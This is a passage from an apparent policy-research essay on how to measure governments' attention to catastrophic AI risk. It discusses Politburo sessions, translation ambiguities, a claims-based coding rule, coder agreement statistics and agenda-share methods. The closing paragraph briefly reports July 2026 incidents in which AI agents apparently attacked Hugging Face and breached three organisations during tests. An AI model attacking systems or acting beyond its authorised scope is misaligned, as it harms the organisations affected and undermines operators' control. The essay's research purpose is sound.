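Legislative plans are official, yet they are almost as hard to interpret. The State Council listed a draft AI law among the items it was preparing in 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a general promise to advance legislation for AI's healthy development. In a commentary that Geopolitechs translated, the law professor Zhang Linghan denied that this showed declining interest, because other laws had dropped out of annual plans and passed later. Her examples weaken the case that interest had fallen, but they equally weaken the original entries as evidence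 that a law was coming.

### A misplaced mention of AGI

AI Safety in China describes the plan's AGI phrase as the first in a major national document since a brief mention at "a Politburo study session in 2023". The reference to that session seems to be a mistake. CSET notes that the only AI study session before April 2025 was in 2018, and People's Daily Online's official list of sessions, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, shows none on AI in 2023.

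The mention almost certainly came from the regular Politburo meeting of 28 April 2023, which was about the economy. Leaders there called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. According to the official list, the Politburo held no study session that April.

The difference matters because the leadership spends about two hours on one subject at a study session, after months of preparation, while AI gets one phrase among dozens at an economic meeting. A researcher who copied the mistake into a dataset would add a third AI session and wrongly conclude that the Politburo had studied AI twice in two years.

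The official list of regular meetings has the opposite weakness because, as with congressional hearings, counting by title misses topics discussed under other headings. None of the list's short summaries for the 14 meetings from 31 March 2025 to 30 June 2026 mentions AI. But Sing Tao Headline's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026) reports that leaders at the 28 April 2026 meeting called for wider use of AI and better AI governance.

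### Signals from the second half of 2026

China's leaders continued to talk about AI in the second half of 2026, mostly in general terms:

- **17 July:** Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and announced measures to help developing countries build AI capacity, as China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reported.
- **30 July:** At its meeting on the economy, the Politburo called for wider use of AI and for improving the AI governance system. The wording comes from a Harbin broadcaster's report, HRB冰城新闻's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026).
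- **13 October:** Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, discussed AI development and governance with foreign executives and academics. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) mentions shared prosperity and "common security", but no particular danger.
- **26–29 October:** The Central Committee held its annual plenum. Global Times' *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) shows that the main business was a resolution on discipline within the Party.

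Xi's conference speech is the strongest of these signals because he chose to give it in person. But he aimed it at an international audience, and a leader may present China as a responsible power abroad without giving the same subject priority at home. The Politburo's line of 30 July was domestic but only a few words long. It referred to a governance "system", while April's referred only to governance. The change might reflect a decision to build new institutions, or only an editor's preference.

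China's leaders devoted the year's only plenum, in October, to Party discipline. Because agenda space is limited, this choice does not show that they thought AI unimportant.

### Original signals and echoes

After the study session of April 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* explains that such public declarations of loyalty to the centre's line are called *biaotai*. If all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland had done the same, a simple count of signals would have risen from 1 to 32. The additional 31 would have shown that provincial leaders had read Xi's speech, but not that each had independently come to worry about AI.

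Echoes still contain some information, because officials choose what to repeat. In the pledge that Lingua Sinica quotes, Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, promised to build up computing power and speed up the use of AI, but did not mention monitoring or emergency response. One quotation is too little to judge a province by, but if most provinces repeated the part about growth and left out the part about risk, that would suggest they thought growth was the centre's higher priority.

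A practical rule is to count a passage as original only if it adds a measure, a deadline or a responsible body, or if a more authoritative document adopts it. Under this rule, the emergency-response language counts once for the study session and again for the Five-Year Plan, because the plan turned a speech into a national commitment. Most of the ministers' remarks in March 2026 would not count, because they restated the plan or the work report. A provincial AI regulation would count as attention by that province, not as further attention by the Politburo.

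Democracies also produce repetition, such as the four British documents about Burnham's announcement. The problem is larger in China because repeating the leader's words is part of an official's job, so the number of repetitions mostly reflects the size of the bureaucracy.

### What remains unpublished

Even the most detailed readouts omit a good deal. On 23 October 2026 the Politburo met to review inspections of central Party and state bodies. The last sentence of the readout, Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2026), states that the meeting also studied "other matters" (其他事项). The January readout contained the same phrase. The phrase could cover AI, a personnel decision or anything else, and the text gives no indication which.

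Some Politburo study sessions are missing from the official record. The official list skips from the 12th, in February 2024, to the 14th, in May, and ends with the 25th, on 28 April 2026. The next session with a public readout was the 27th, on 30 July. Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) reported that Party media had never announced the 26th. The outlet is strongly hostile to the Party, so its claims need checking, but the gap in the official numbering supports this one.

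Because the sessions are numbered, outsiders can tell how many they have missed. The public knows the subjects of 25 of the first 27 sessions in the Politburo's current term, or about 93%. At most two could therefore have been secret sessions on AI, and there is no particular reason to think that either was. The public knows far less about what people said in the sessions, since even a published session yields only a short summary of one person's speech.

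Documents in other channels have no public numbers. Ministries and research institutes send leaders internal reports, and leaders can write instructions on them, which officials treat as orders. The Politburo Standing Committee discusses policy without publishing regular readouts, and Party commissions coordinate ministries on subjects such as cyberspace and national security. Xi could read a scientist's warning about loss of control and order a ministry to act on it without leaving any public trace. Outsiders do not know how many documents pass through these channels or how many of them concern catastrophic AI risk.

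## Recognising catastrophic risk across languages and political vocabularies

After finding the right documents, a researcher still has to decide which passages are about catastrophic AI risk. Keywords are unreliable even in one language. They are less reliable across several because a phrase and its dictionary translation often cover different subjects. "AI safety" in a British statement, *anquan* in a Chinese plan and "systemic risk" in an EU law overlap in meaning, but each term also appears in texts unrelated to mass death or loss of control.

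### Words that cover different ground

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and its sense depends on the words around it. *Zhengzhi anquan*, political security, mainly means the security of Party rule. *Neirong anquan*, content security, largely means keeping forbidden material offline. *Anquan shengchan*, safe production, means preventing accidents in workplaces such as mines and factories. When officials write about the *anquan* of AI, they could mean any of these, or preventing a loss of control over AI.

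Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice changes how a passage reads. *AI Safety in China* translates a call by China's planning commission as one for an "AI safety" framework, but "AI security" would be equally correct. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the two names can be identical in Chinese. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* can also mean either "safety" or "security".

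Two unrelated passages can also share most of their vocabulary. A draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, quoted in The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), promised to use AI in "security governance" and to improve early warning and immediate response. Officials would presumably use AI to detect threats to public order. Elsewhere, the plan provides for early warning and emergency response because AI itself may be the threat. A search for "AI" near "early warning" would return both passages.

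*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) causes a different confusion because, as AI Safety in China notes, it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". The Five-Year Plan also calls for "general-purpose large models", a phrase that normally uses the same adjective, *tongyong*, in Chinese. The usual Chinese name for what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model contains all six characters of the term, so a Chinese keyword search for AGI would repeatedly match a Chinese translation of the EU AI Act.

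The EU's closest term for catastrophic risk is "systemic risk", which bank regulators had long used for failures that spread through the financial system. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would cover an engineered pandemic, but it might also cover discrimination by a very popular chatbot.

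Politicians in Washington often use the language of catastrophe to talk about China. At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi told the House Select Committee on the CCP that "if the CCP dominates AI, we face extreme risks". His next example was the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek sending Americans' data to Beijing. Nathaniel Moran described AI that would do its own research in ways "that we can't control", without using the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "rogue". A keyword search for extreme risks would have missed Moran's remark about control while counting Krishnamoorthi's about data.

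### Two names for one dialogue

The Chinese and US governments use different names for their talks with each other. In May 2026 China's Foreign Ministry announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump then began promoting a new name for the technology, "super intelligence", or SI, which he wanted Americans to use. At the United Nations on 22 September he argued that the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

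After the two leaders met in Washington later that week, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The table compares the White House's wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
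|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Emergencies | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |

The two accounts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's record does not support that claim. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term. Two days later, another ministry statement still used "artificial intelligence".

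On 29 September Trump made the new name official. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes an executive order that directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and policy documents. The order gives the term the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, so it covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. Older documents keep their wording. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a passage from the order stating that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

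Before the order, "superintelligence" was one of the better English keywords for catastrophic risk, since people mostly used it for AI far more capable than humans. In American government documents it now mostly means AI. A researcher who counts the word will find a surge of apparent concern in late 2026, and one who counts "artificial intelligence" will find an apparent collapse in attention, though neither would reflect a change in what officials thought. The order does not bind Congress, and existing statutes still say "artificial intelligence", so researchers now need different search terms for two branches of the same government.

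News reports also use "SI" inconsistently. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a dialogue "on SI", Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) inserted "[superintelligence]" into the quotation as an explanation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for ordinary military AI. The same article quotes an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on how hard it would be for people to control a superintelligence, and a call by Representative Yassamin Ansari to ban it. Ansari's statement clearly signals concern about catastrophe, unlike the article's many uses of "SI".

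### A rule about claims

Coders can avoid most of these traps if they look for claims instead of words. A passage shows political attention to catastrophic AI risk if it has three elements:

- **A severe harm.** The passage names mass death, lasting loss of human control or something on that scale. This excludes deepfakes and lost jobs.
- **A mechanism.** AI causes the harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its operators' intentions. A rival country building AI first is not a mechanism.
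- **A response.** The speaker or document claims that government should do something about it. This excludes bare descriptions, such as the British minister's answer that many experts take loss of control seriously.

The coder marks each element as *explicit* if the passage states it, *implied* if an informed native reader could reasonably take the passage to mean it, and *absent* otherwise. The passage gets the lowest code among its three elements, so a passage with two explicit elements and one implied element is coded as implied.

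When reading American texts, it helps to replace China with Canada. If the danger disappears, the passage was about rivalry rather than catastrophic risk. Krishnamoorthi's "extreme risks" from CCP dominance fail this test, but his demand that neither American nor Chinese AI be released until it is safe passes, because it applies no matter who builds the system.

The rule also covers the two names for the dialogue. Both governments mention risks without naming a severe harm, so both accounts are coded "absent", whatever they call the technology. Bessent, however, said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His statement makes the mechanisms and the response explicit, and at least implies the severe harm.

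The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. After the leaders met again on 19 November, Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's account of the meeting was about keeping people involved in military decisions. A government can promise that a human will approve each strike without having considered whether an AI system might escape human control altogether. Xi's remark therefore only implies the risk of losing control of AI.

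### Four passages coded

The table shows how the rule applies to four passages from the documents in earlier sections. The Krishnamoorthi passage is the part of his opening statement about rogue AI. The AI Act passage is recital 110, a paragraph of the explanatory preamble, read together with the duties it explains.

| Passage | Severe harm | Mechanism | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
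| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | Explicit: the last humans fight an AI army | Explicit: AI breaks loose from human control | Explicit: a bill on AGI safety | **Explicit** |
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | Implied: "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Implied: a call to ensure "controllability" | Explicit: laws, monitoring, emergency response | **Implied** |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Absent: data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | Absent: no route to a catastrophe | Explicit: risk management, early warning, emergency response | **Absent** |
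| EU AI Act, 2024 | Implied: major accidents, serious consequences for public health | Explicit: weapons development, problems of control | Explicit: developers must assess and reduce the risks | **Implied** |

Krishnamoorthi is the easiest case to code. He told the House Select Committee on the CCP that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. His example of severe harm came from a film, which a strict coder might object to, but he called it a "nightmare scenario" that should be a wake-up call for Congress, so he was using fiction to describe a danger he wanted legislators to take seriously. Jill Tokuda's question at the same hearing, about a loss of control creating an independent AI actor, is harder. She spoke of having to "contend with" such an actor, which implies a response without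 proposing one, so her passage is coded as "implied".

The Politburo readout shows why the middle code, "implied", is necessary. Xi's request for "early warning for risks, and emergency response", as CSET translates it, could refer to a catastrophe or to something like a data leak. Coding it as "implied" records that uncertainty, whereas a coder limited to yes or no would have to guess.

The Five-Year Plan gets a lower code than the readout, despite its similar wording, because it names only ordinary harms. This result depends on how much text the coder reads at once. AI Safety in China found the plan's safety content spread over several sections. A coder who saw only the words about early warning and emergency response, without the examples, would probably code the plan as "implied", like the readout. Researchers therefore need to choose one unit of text for all countries before coding starts.

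Whether the AI Act counts as recognising catastrophic risk depends on which part of it is read. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions no mechanism. Recital 110 lists several, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves. It also lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content. The recital refers to "major accidents" but not to mass death, so harm on that scale is only implied.

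The rule therefore places a binding law below a speech that took its description of the danger from *The Matrix*. This is acceptable as long as readers don't treat the codes as a ranking of commitment, since they measure how clearly a passage addresses catastrophe and not how much authority it has. However, the rule will tend to find more explicit passages in Congress than in Chinese documents, even if concern is equal, because legislators speaking for five minutes on camera have reason to be vivid, while officials drafting a plan or a readout have reason to be general.

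Researchers can limit this bias by reporting two totals for each country, one counting only explicit passages and one that also counts implied ones. If a country's rank is the same on both, the bias matters little for the comparison. Otherwise, its rank depends on how coders interpret vague language.

### Checking coders and language models

Coders should read documents in the original language, because a translator has already settled the ambiguities that the coder is supposed to judge. Translations can still help coders find those ambiguities. The Five-Year Plan has at least two English versions, EUCLERA's *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* and Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which sets an AI-made translation beside the Chinese. Coders can compare the two and recheck the Chinese wherever they differ.

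In *double coding*, two people code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages on which they match, but this is misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages and each marks 50 as being about catastrophe, but only 20 passages are marked by both. They also agree that 920 passages are about something else, so they match on 94% of passages, even though each rejected most of the passages the other had marked.

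*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked 5% of passages at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a related score that also works with more than two coders and with ordered codes such as absent, implied and explicit. Researchers often want it to reach 0.8 and treat results below about 0.67 as unusable. They should calculate it separately for each language, because a good average can hide poor agreement in one of them.

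High agreement does not prove that the coders are right. Two English speakers who read "AGI" in a translation may agree completely and both misunderstand the Chinese. So researchers also need a reference set for each language, in which native speakers who know the country's politics have discussed the difficult passages and settled on an answer. They can then compare any coder with it, human or machine, and calculate two error rates:

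- **Sensitivity** is the share of passages about catastrophic risk that the coder finds.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other passages that the coder correctly rejects.

The reference set has to be larger than one might expect. If 4% of passages are about catastrophe, a random sample of 500 contains about 20 of them. Finding ten of those 20 gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.50, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding passages that look relevant, then weighting the results to match the full collection, is more efficient than drawing a larger random sample.

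EU law offers an unusually good test of whether a classifier works consistently across languages. The AI Act exists in 24 official languages with equal legal force, so a classifier should give the same article the same code in German, Spanish and Polish, and any difference is a classifier error. No such test exists for official Chinese, although coders in both languages could code both versions of a bilingual text.

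Language models can read far more text than a team of human coders, and published evidence on their performance in several languages is fairly encouraging. In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts in annotating political text*, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) compared GPT-4 with experts on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. GPT-4 classified texts as political or not and rated their negativity, sentiment and ideology. It matched the experts up to 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell on longer articles, but only very slightly on non-English texts. Accuracy improved when a human settled the cases where repeated runs gave different answers.

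*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje et al., 2024) tested several GPT models on 47,925 tweets and headlines in 12 languages. The models' ratings of emotion, offensiveness and similar qualities correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English word lists. This is a strong argument against keyword counts. Newer versions improved most in less widely spoken languages, and models have advanced a good deal since.

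These results may not carry over to catastrophic risk. Deciding whether a headline is angry is easier than deciding whether "unprecedented risks" in a readout implies a catastrophe, and the relevant documents are much longer than tweets. High accuracy also means little when the subject is rare. If 4% of passages are about catastrophe, a model that labels every passage "no" is 96% accurate but finds none of them. Researchers should therefore measure a model's sensitivity and specificity on their own documents, in each language, and repeat the test when they change models.

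### Correcting the observed share

Once researchers know the two error rates, they can correct a count for them. Let p be the true share of passages about catastrophic risk and q the share that the classifier marks. The classifier marks some of the relevant passages and, by mistake, some of the others:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

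The following figures are invented. The classifier works well in country A's language but raises a few more false alarms there, and it misses half of the relevant passages in country B's:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share (q) | 6% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Corrected share (p) | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Country A seemed to give the risk twice as much attention as country B, but B is slightly ahead after correction for the classifier's errors. In 1,000 passages from A, the classifier marks 60, of which about 31 are relevant and 29 are false alarms. A false alarm rate of 3% therefore accounts for almost half of the passages it marks in A. In 1,000 passages from B, it marks only 30, of which about 20 are relevant, and misses another 20 relevant passages.

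The new order is sensitive to small changes in A's specificity. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.97, A's corrected share would be 5.1% and A would lead again. At 0.96, the share would fall to 2.6%. The correction is therefore a reason to distrust the original two-to-one gap, but not to conclude that B pays more attention than A.

The formula can also fail outright. If the observed share is smaller than the false alarm rate, the corrected share comes out negative, which means the error rates do not fit the documents. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

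More often, the formula will give a plausible answer that is wrong because the error rates have changed. Suppose researchers trained and tested a classifier on American documents from 2025, and it learned to rely on the word "superintelligence". After Trump's order of September 2026, it would start marking routine agency reports as warnings of catastrophe. Its specificity would drop, but the researchers would still be using the old figure, so the correction would leave most of the false alarms in America's total. China's total would not change, because its officials kept their own word for AI.

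## Putting unlike signals on a common scale

After researchers have coded which passages are about catastrophic AI risk, they still need a way to compare a passage in a Politburo readout with one in a congressional transcript. They can try to put the two on a common scale in four ways. They can divide the number of items on AI by the number of other items the same forum handled, compare each country with its own past, treat attention as a hidden quantity that produces all the signals, or compare how governments responded to the same event.

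### Share of agenda

The *share of agenda* is the number of items on an issue divided by all the items that the same forum handled in the same period:

share of agenda = items on the issue / all items in the forum

Measuring a topic's share of discussions corrects for how often a forum meets, which the AI Index's count of mentions does not. It can also correct for secrecy. Suppose the mayor of Weston held 200 discussions in a year, 10 of them about the swimming pool, and published notes on only 40, 2 of them about the pool. The pool's share is 5% in both the discussions and the notes, because the notes cover 20% of the pool discussions and 20% of the total.

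The method assumes that people using a forum are as open about the issue as they are about everything else. If the mayor had published only one of her two notes on the pool, the pool's share would have fallen to 2.6%. Chinese leaders may well be less open about AI than about flood control, since AI has military uses.

The Politburo's study sessions suit this method because the Party numbers them. Between them, the lists kept by People's Daily Online and CSIS, a think tank in Washington, cover 25 of the current Politburo's first 27 sessions. Of these, only the one in April 2025 was on AI. Its share depends on which sessions the researcher includes:

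| Sessions included | On AI | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 23 | 1 | 4.3% | 0.1% to 22% |
| All 27 to July 2026 | 1 | 3.7% | 0.1% to 19% |
| The 25 with a known subject | 1 | 4.0% | 0.1% to 20% |
| The five held in 2025 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |

The intervals need careful reading because there is no sampling error if the question is only what the Politburo did, since the list covers nearly every session. The uncertainty then comes from the two sessions whose subject is unknown. The share is 3.7% if neither was on AI and 11% (3 out of 27) if both were.

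The 95% intervals instead estimate how strongly the leaders tend to choose AI, assuming that each session is an independent draw with the same unknown probability of being about AI. The upper limit of 19% is the probability at which 27 draws would produce at most one AI session only 2.5% of the time. One AI session in 27 is too little evidence to distinguish leaders who almost never choose AI from leaders who choose it for nearly one session in five.

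Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the subjects are not independent draws. After a session on AI in April, another in June is unlikely. Some subjects also follow the calendar. The July sessions of 2023, 2024 and 2026 were all about the armed forces or defence, and Xinhua noted that the 2026 session came just before Army Day on 1 August.

The share also depends on what counts as a session on AI. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), an Indian think tank's review of the Politburo's 2025 meetings, shows that AI came up in two other sessions that year. In February, at a session on public safety, Xi listed AI security alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents and food safety. The November session was on governing the internet, and CSIS's translation, *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, has seven paragraphs on Xi's speech,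 one of which covers AI and big data. Counting every session that mentions AI would raise the total to at least 3 out of 27, or 11%. Including the July 2026 session, which covered the military's "intelligent technology", would make it 4, or 15%.

None of these figures is the share for catastrophic AI risk. Under the claims rule, the April 2025 readout counts only as "implied", so the number of explicit sessions is zero. Zero in 27 sessions is compatible with a true probability of up to about 13%, but putting zero into the 1/R formula would make the risk look infinitely neglected.

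The same formula gives a US committee's share. Suppose a House committee held 80 hearings between October 2022 and July 2026, the period covered by the 27 Politburo sessions, and 4 were on AI. Its share would be 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 12%. That is higher than the Politburo's 3.7%, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Real committees publish their calendars, so researchers can make this calculation for any of them. But those months span three Congresses, and committees' chairs, members and sometimes responsibilities change from one Congress to the next. A technology committee is also bound to spend more of its time on AI than the Politburo, which deals with every area of policy. The share of all congressional hearings that are about AI would be a fairer comparison, because Congress as a whole also covers every area.

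### The Comparative Agendas Project

To calculate shares for many countries, researchers have to classify everything each forum handled, including hearings on farming and laws on pensions. The Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that grew out of Baumgartner and Jones's work on the United States, does this with a shared codebook of about 20 broad topics, such as health, defence and technology, and more than 200 subtopics. Coders give each hearing, law or speech the code that best fits its subject, regardless of whether the speaker was for or against something.

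The Comparative Agendas Project would give a researcher ready-made denominators for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not for China. Yang and Zhou (2024) noted in *The Rhythm of Government* that data for China were not yet available. The project's website lists China and Russia among nine projects in development. It also carries *Policy Punctuations in China* (2023), a short notice about an article by Xiaolei Qin and Jing Huang that describes some of the Chinese data. None of the 20 established projects covers a one-party state, so the best tool for comparing agendas currently has the same gap as the AI Index.

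Researchers have already shown that they can code Chinese documents in this way. Chen and Thomson (2023), in *Policy Punctuations and Issue Diversity on the Chinese Government Agenda, 1949-2022*, applied the codebook to all of China's five-year plans and national laws from those years. They measured how widely attention was spread with *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the agenda. Entropy is zero when one topic takes up the whole agenda and highest when all topics have equal shares. Chen and Thomson found that the Chinese agenda had become more diverse, which they attribute to economic growth, the move towards markets and modernisation. As an agenda becomes more diverse, a topic's share can fall without anyone losing interest in it. For example, if an agenda expands from 10 equally important topics to 20, each topic's share drops from 10% to 5%.

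Yang and Zhou studied 2,840 executive meetings of China's central and provincial governments. They found that the central government's attention was about as concentrated as that of the British and Australian governments, though mostly on the economy. This is encouraging for comparing shares of attention, because a 4% share would mean something quite different in a government that discussed only three subjects. But they didn't study the Party bodies above the government, where concentration may be different.

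Researchers cannot identify attention to catastrophic AI risk from the codebook alone. The House hearing of June 2025 on AI and China would get one code, perhaps technology, defence or international affairs, which would not show that members asked about loss of control. To calculate the share of attention given to catastrophic risk, researchers could take the denominator from the project and the numerator from their own coding of claims.

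### Change against a country's own past

Instead of comparing China with the United States, a researcher can compare each country with itself at an earlier date. If A is real attention and c is coverage, the recorded change is

c·A₂ / c·A₁ = A₂ / A₁

Coverage cancels out again, this time because the numerator and denominator come from the same country. The method assumes that coverage stays the same over time, which is often more plausible than assuming it is the same in China and the United States.

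The Politburo's economic meetings are easy to compare from year to year, because they are held at about the same time each year and the readouts follow a standard format. Takshashila Institution's summaries of the April and July 2025 meetings do not mention AI governance, while the readouts of the April and July 2026 meetings included a call to improve it. This is a small sign of change, but a researcher should check it against the full 2025 readouts, because the summaries may have left out a short phrase.

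The method fails when coverage, the share of discussions that enter the public record, changes. Suppose leaders discuss AI 10 times in one year and 20 times the next, but coverage falls from 40% to 20%. The public record contains four discussions each year, so attention appears flat although it has doubled. Britain's new Cabinet committee could cause this error. In the United States, Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" causes a related error, because the same search terms now find different documents.

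Within-country change also doesn't measure how much attention a country pays. The number of witnesses at AI hearings in Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, about twentyfold. If another country's count rose from 1 to 30 over the same period, its growth would be faster, but it might still pay less attention. Countries that started early look worst on this measure. Britain hosted a summit on catastrophic risks in 2023, so a researcher who measures change from that year will find less growth there than in a country that was then ignoring the subject.

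### Attention as a hidden quantity

A *latent-attention model* treats attention as something nobody can observe directly, and estimates it from several forums at once. Psychologists use similar models to estimate a student's ability from answers to test questions. A simple version gives each forum two numbers of its own:

log(expected signals) = baseline + sensitivity × attention

The *baseline* is how many signals the forum produces regardless of how concerned politicians are. The *sensitivity* is how much that number changes when their concern changes. The AI Index's count of mentions in China's work report has a sensitivity close to zero, because it cannot exceed one a year. Hearings in Congress are more sensitive, at least when a concerned member chairs the committee.

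Within one country, this works well if the signals from different forums rise and fall together. If British ministerial statements, parliamentary questions and committee letters all become more frequent in the same month, the model's estimate of attention rises. If only the letters do, the model attributes most of the change to chance or to something specific to letters.

The model's assumption that the forums are separate sources of evidence, linked only by attention, does not hold in China. Yang and Zhou found that each additional mention of a policy area by the central government was associated with about 1.9% more mentions by provincial governments. Treating 31 provincial governments as 31 independent sources would make the model's estimate look far more precise than it is.

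### Why levels cannot be separated from forums

Comparing levels between countries is much harder. Take the record of the two towns from the beginning, with eight public discussions of the pool in Easton and two in Weston. Two explanations fit it equally well:

| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, unequal openness | 10 discussions × 80% coverage = 8 | 10 discussions × 20% coverage = 2 |
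| Unequal attention, equal openness | 10 discussions × 80% coverage = 8 | 2.5 discussions × 80% coverage = 2 |

In the model, coverage is part of the baseline. If a researcher raises Weston's attention and lowers its baseline to match, the predicted number of signals stays the same, so no amount of data on those signals can show which combination is right. More forums do not help, because each one in Weston has its own unknown baseline. More years of data show how attention in Weston changed, but not its starting level.

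The size of a change has the same problem. Doubling the hidden attention scale for one country and halving every sensitivity in that country again leaves the predictions unchanged. The model therefore fits equally well whether a given increase in signals means that Chinese leaders became much more worried or that their forums respond strongly to a little worry.

Statistical software will still produce a ranking, because researchers have to give it starting assumptions. A common one is that baselines in all countries come from the same distribution. This amounts to assuming that the forums are about equally open on average, and it would push the estimate towards the second row of the table. The published ranking could look precise but contain almost no information about who pays more attention.

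To separate a country's level of attention from the effect of the forum where it is measured, researchers need something common to both countries, such as a shared forum. Every government speaks at the United Nations under similar rules, so a researcher might assume the same baseline for all of them. However, leaders speak there largely to foreign audiences, so a higher score may reflect foreign policy rather than attention at home.

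### Expert surveys and anchoring vignettes

Experts could also rate each government's attention on the same scale. But a China specialist who is used to vague readouts may call one clear sentence "strong attention", while a specialist on Congress would call it "weak".

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed *anchoring vignettes* for problems of this kind. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate short descriptions of imaginary people. In one application, respondents in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in government. The raw answers suggested that the Chinese had more say than the Mexicans, who lived in a democracy. The order reversed when King and colleagues compared these answers with the vignette ratings, because the Chinese respondents had applied a lower standard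 for what counted as having a say.

For AI, the vignettes would describe imaginary governments. One might say that the leader mentions the danger in a speech once a year and orders nothing. Another might say that the top leaders spend two hours on it and tell a ministry to prepare for an emergency. Here is how the correction might work, with invented ratings from 0 to 10:

| | China specialist | UK specialist |
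|---|---|---|
| Rating of the real government | 6 | 5 |
| Rating of the speech-only government | 3 | 2 |
| Rating of the emergency-planning government | 7 | 4 |
| Corrected position | Between the two vignettes | Above both vignettes |

China leads on the raw ratings, but the UK leads once the researcher places each government relative to the vignettes.

The method relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that experts use the scale in the same way for the imaginary governments as for the real one. *Vignette equivalence* means that all experts understand each vignette in the same way. A vignette about a "committee hearing" would break the second assumption, because a hearing would be extraordinary in Beijing and routine in Washington. The vignettes should therefore mention time, people and orders without naming a forum.

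Vignettes correct for differences in how experts use the scale, but they can't make up for information the experts lack. If China specialists know only what the readouts contain, their ratings will have the same gaps in coverage as a count. Former officials, and foreign diplomats who meet Chinese leaders, might know more, though they are few and may have reasons to be discreet. A survey could also include people who know two countries well enough to rate both, since their ratings would directly connect the two countries' scales.

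### Responses to the July 2026 incidents

An event that every government learns about at the same time provides another basis for comparison. Several such events occurred in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

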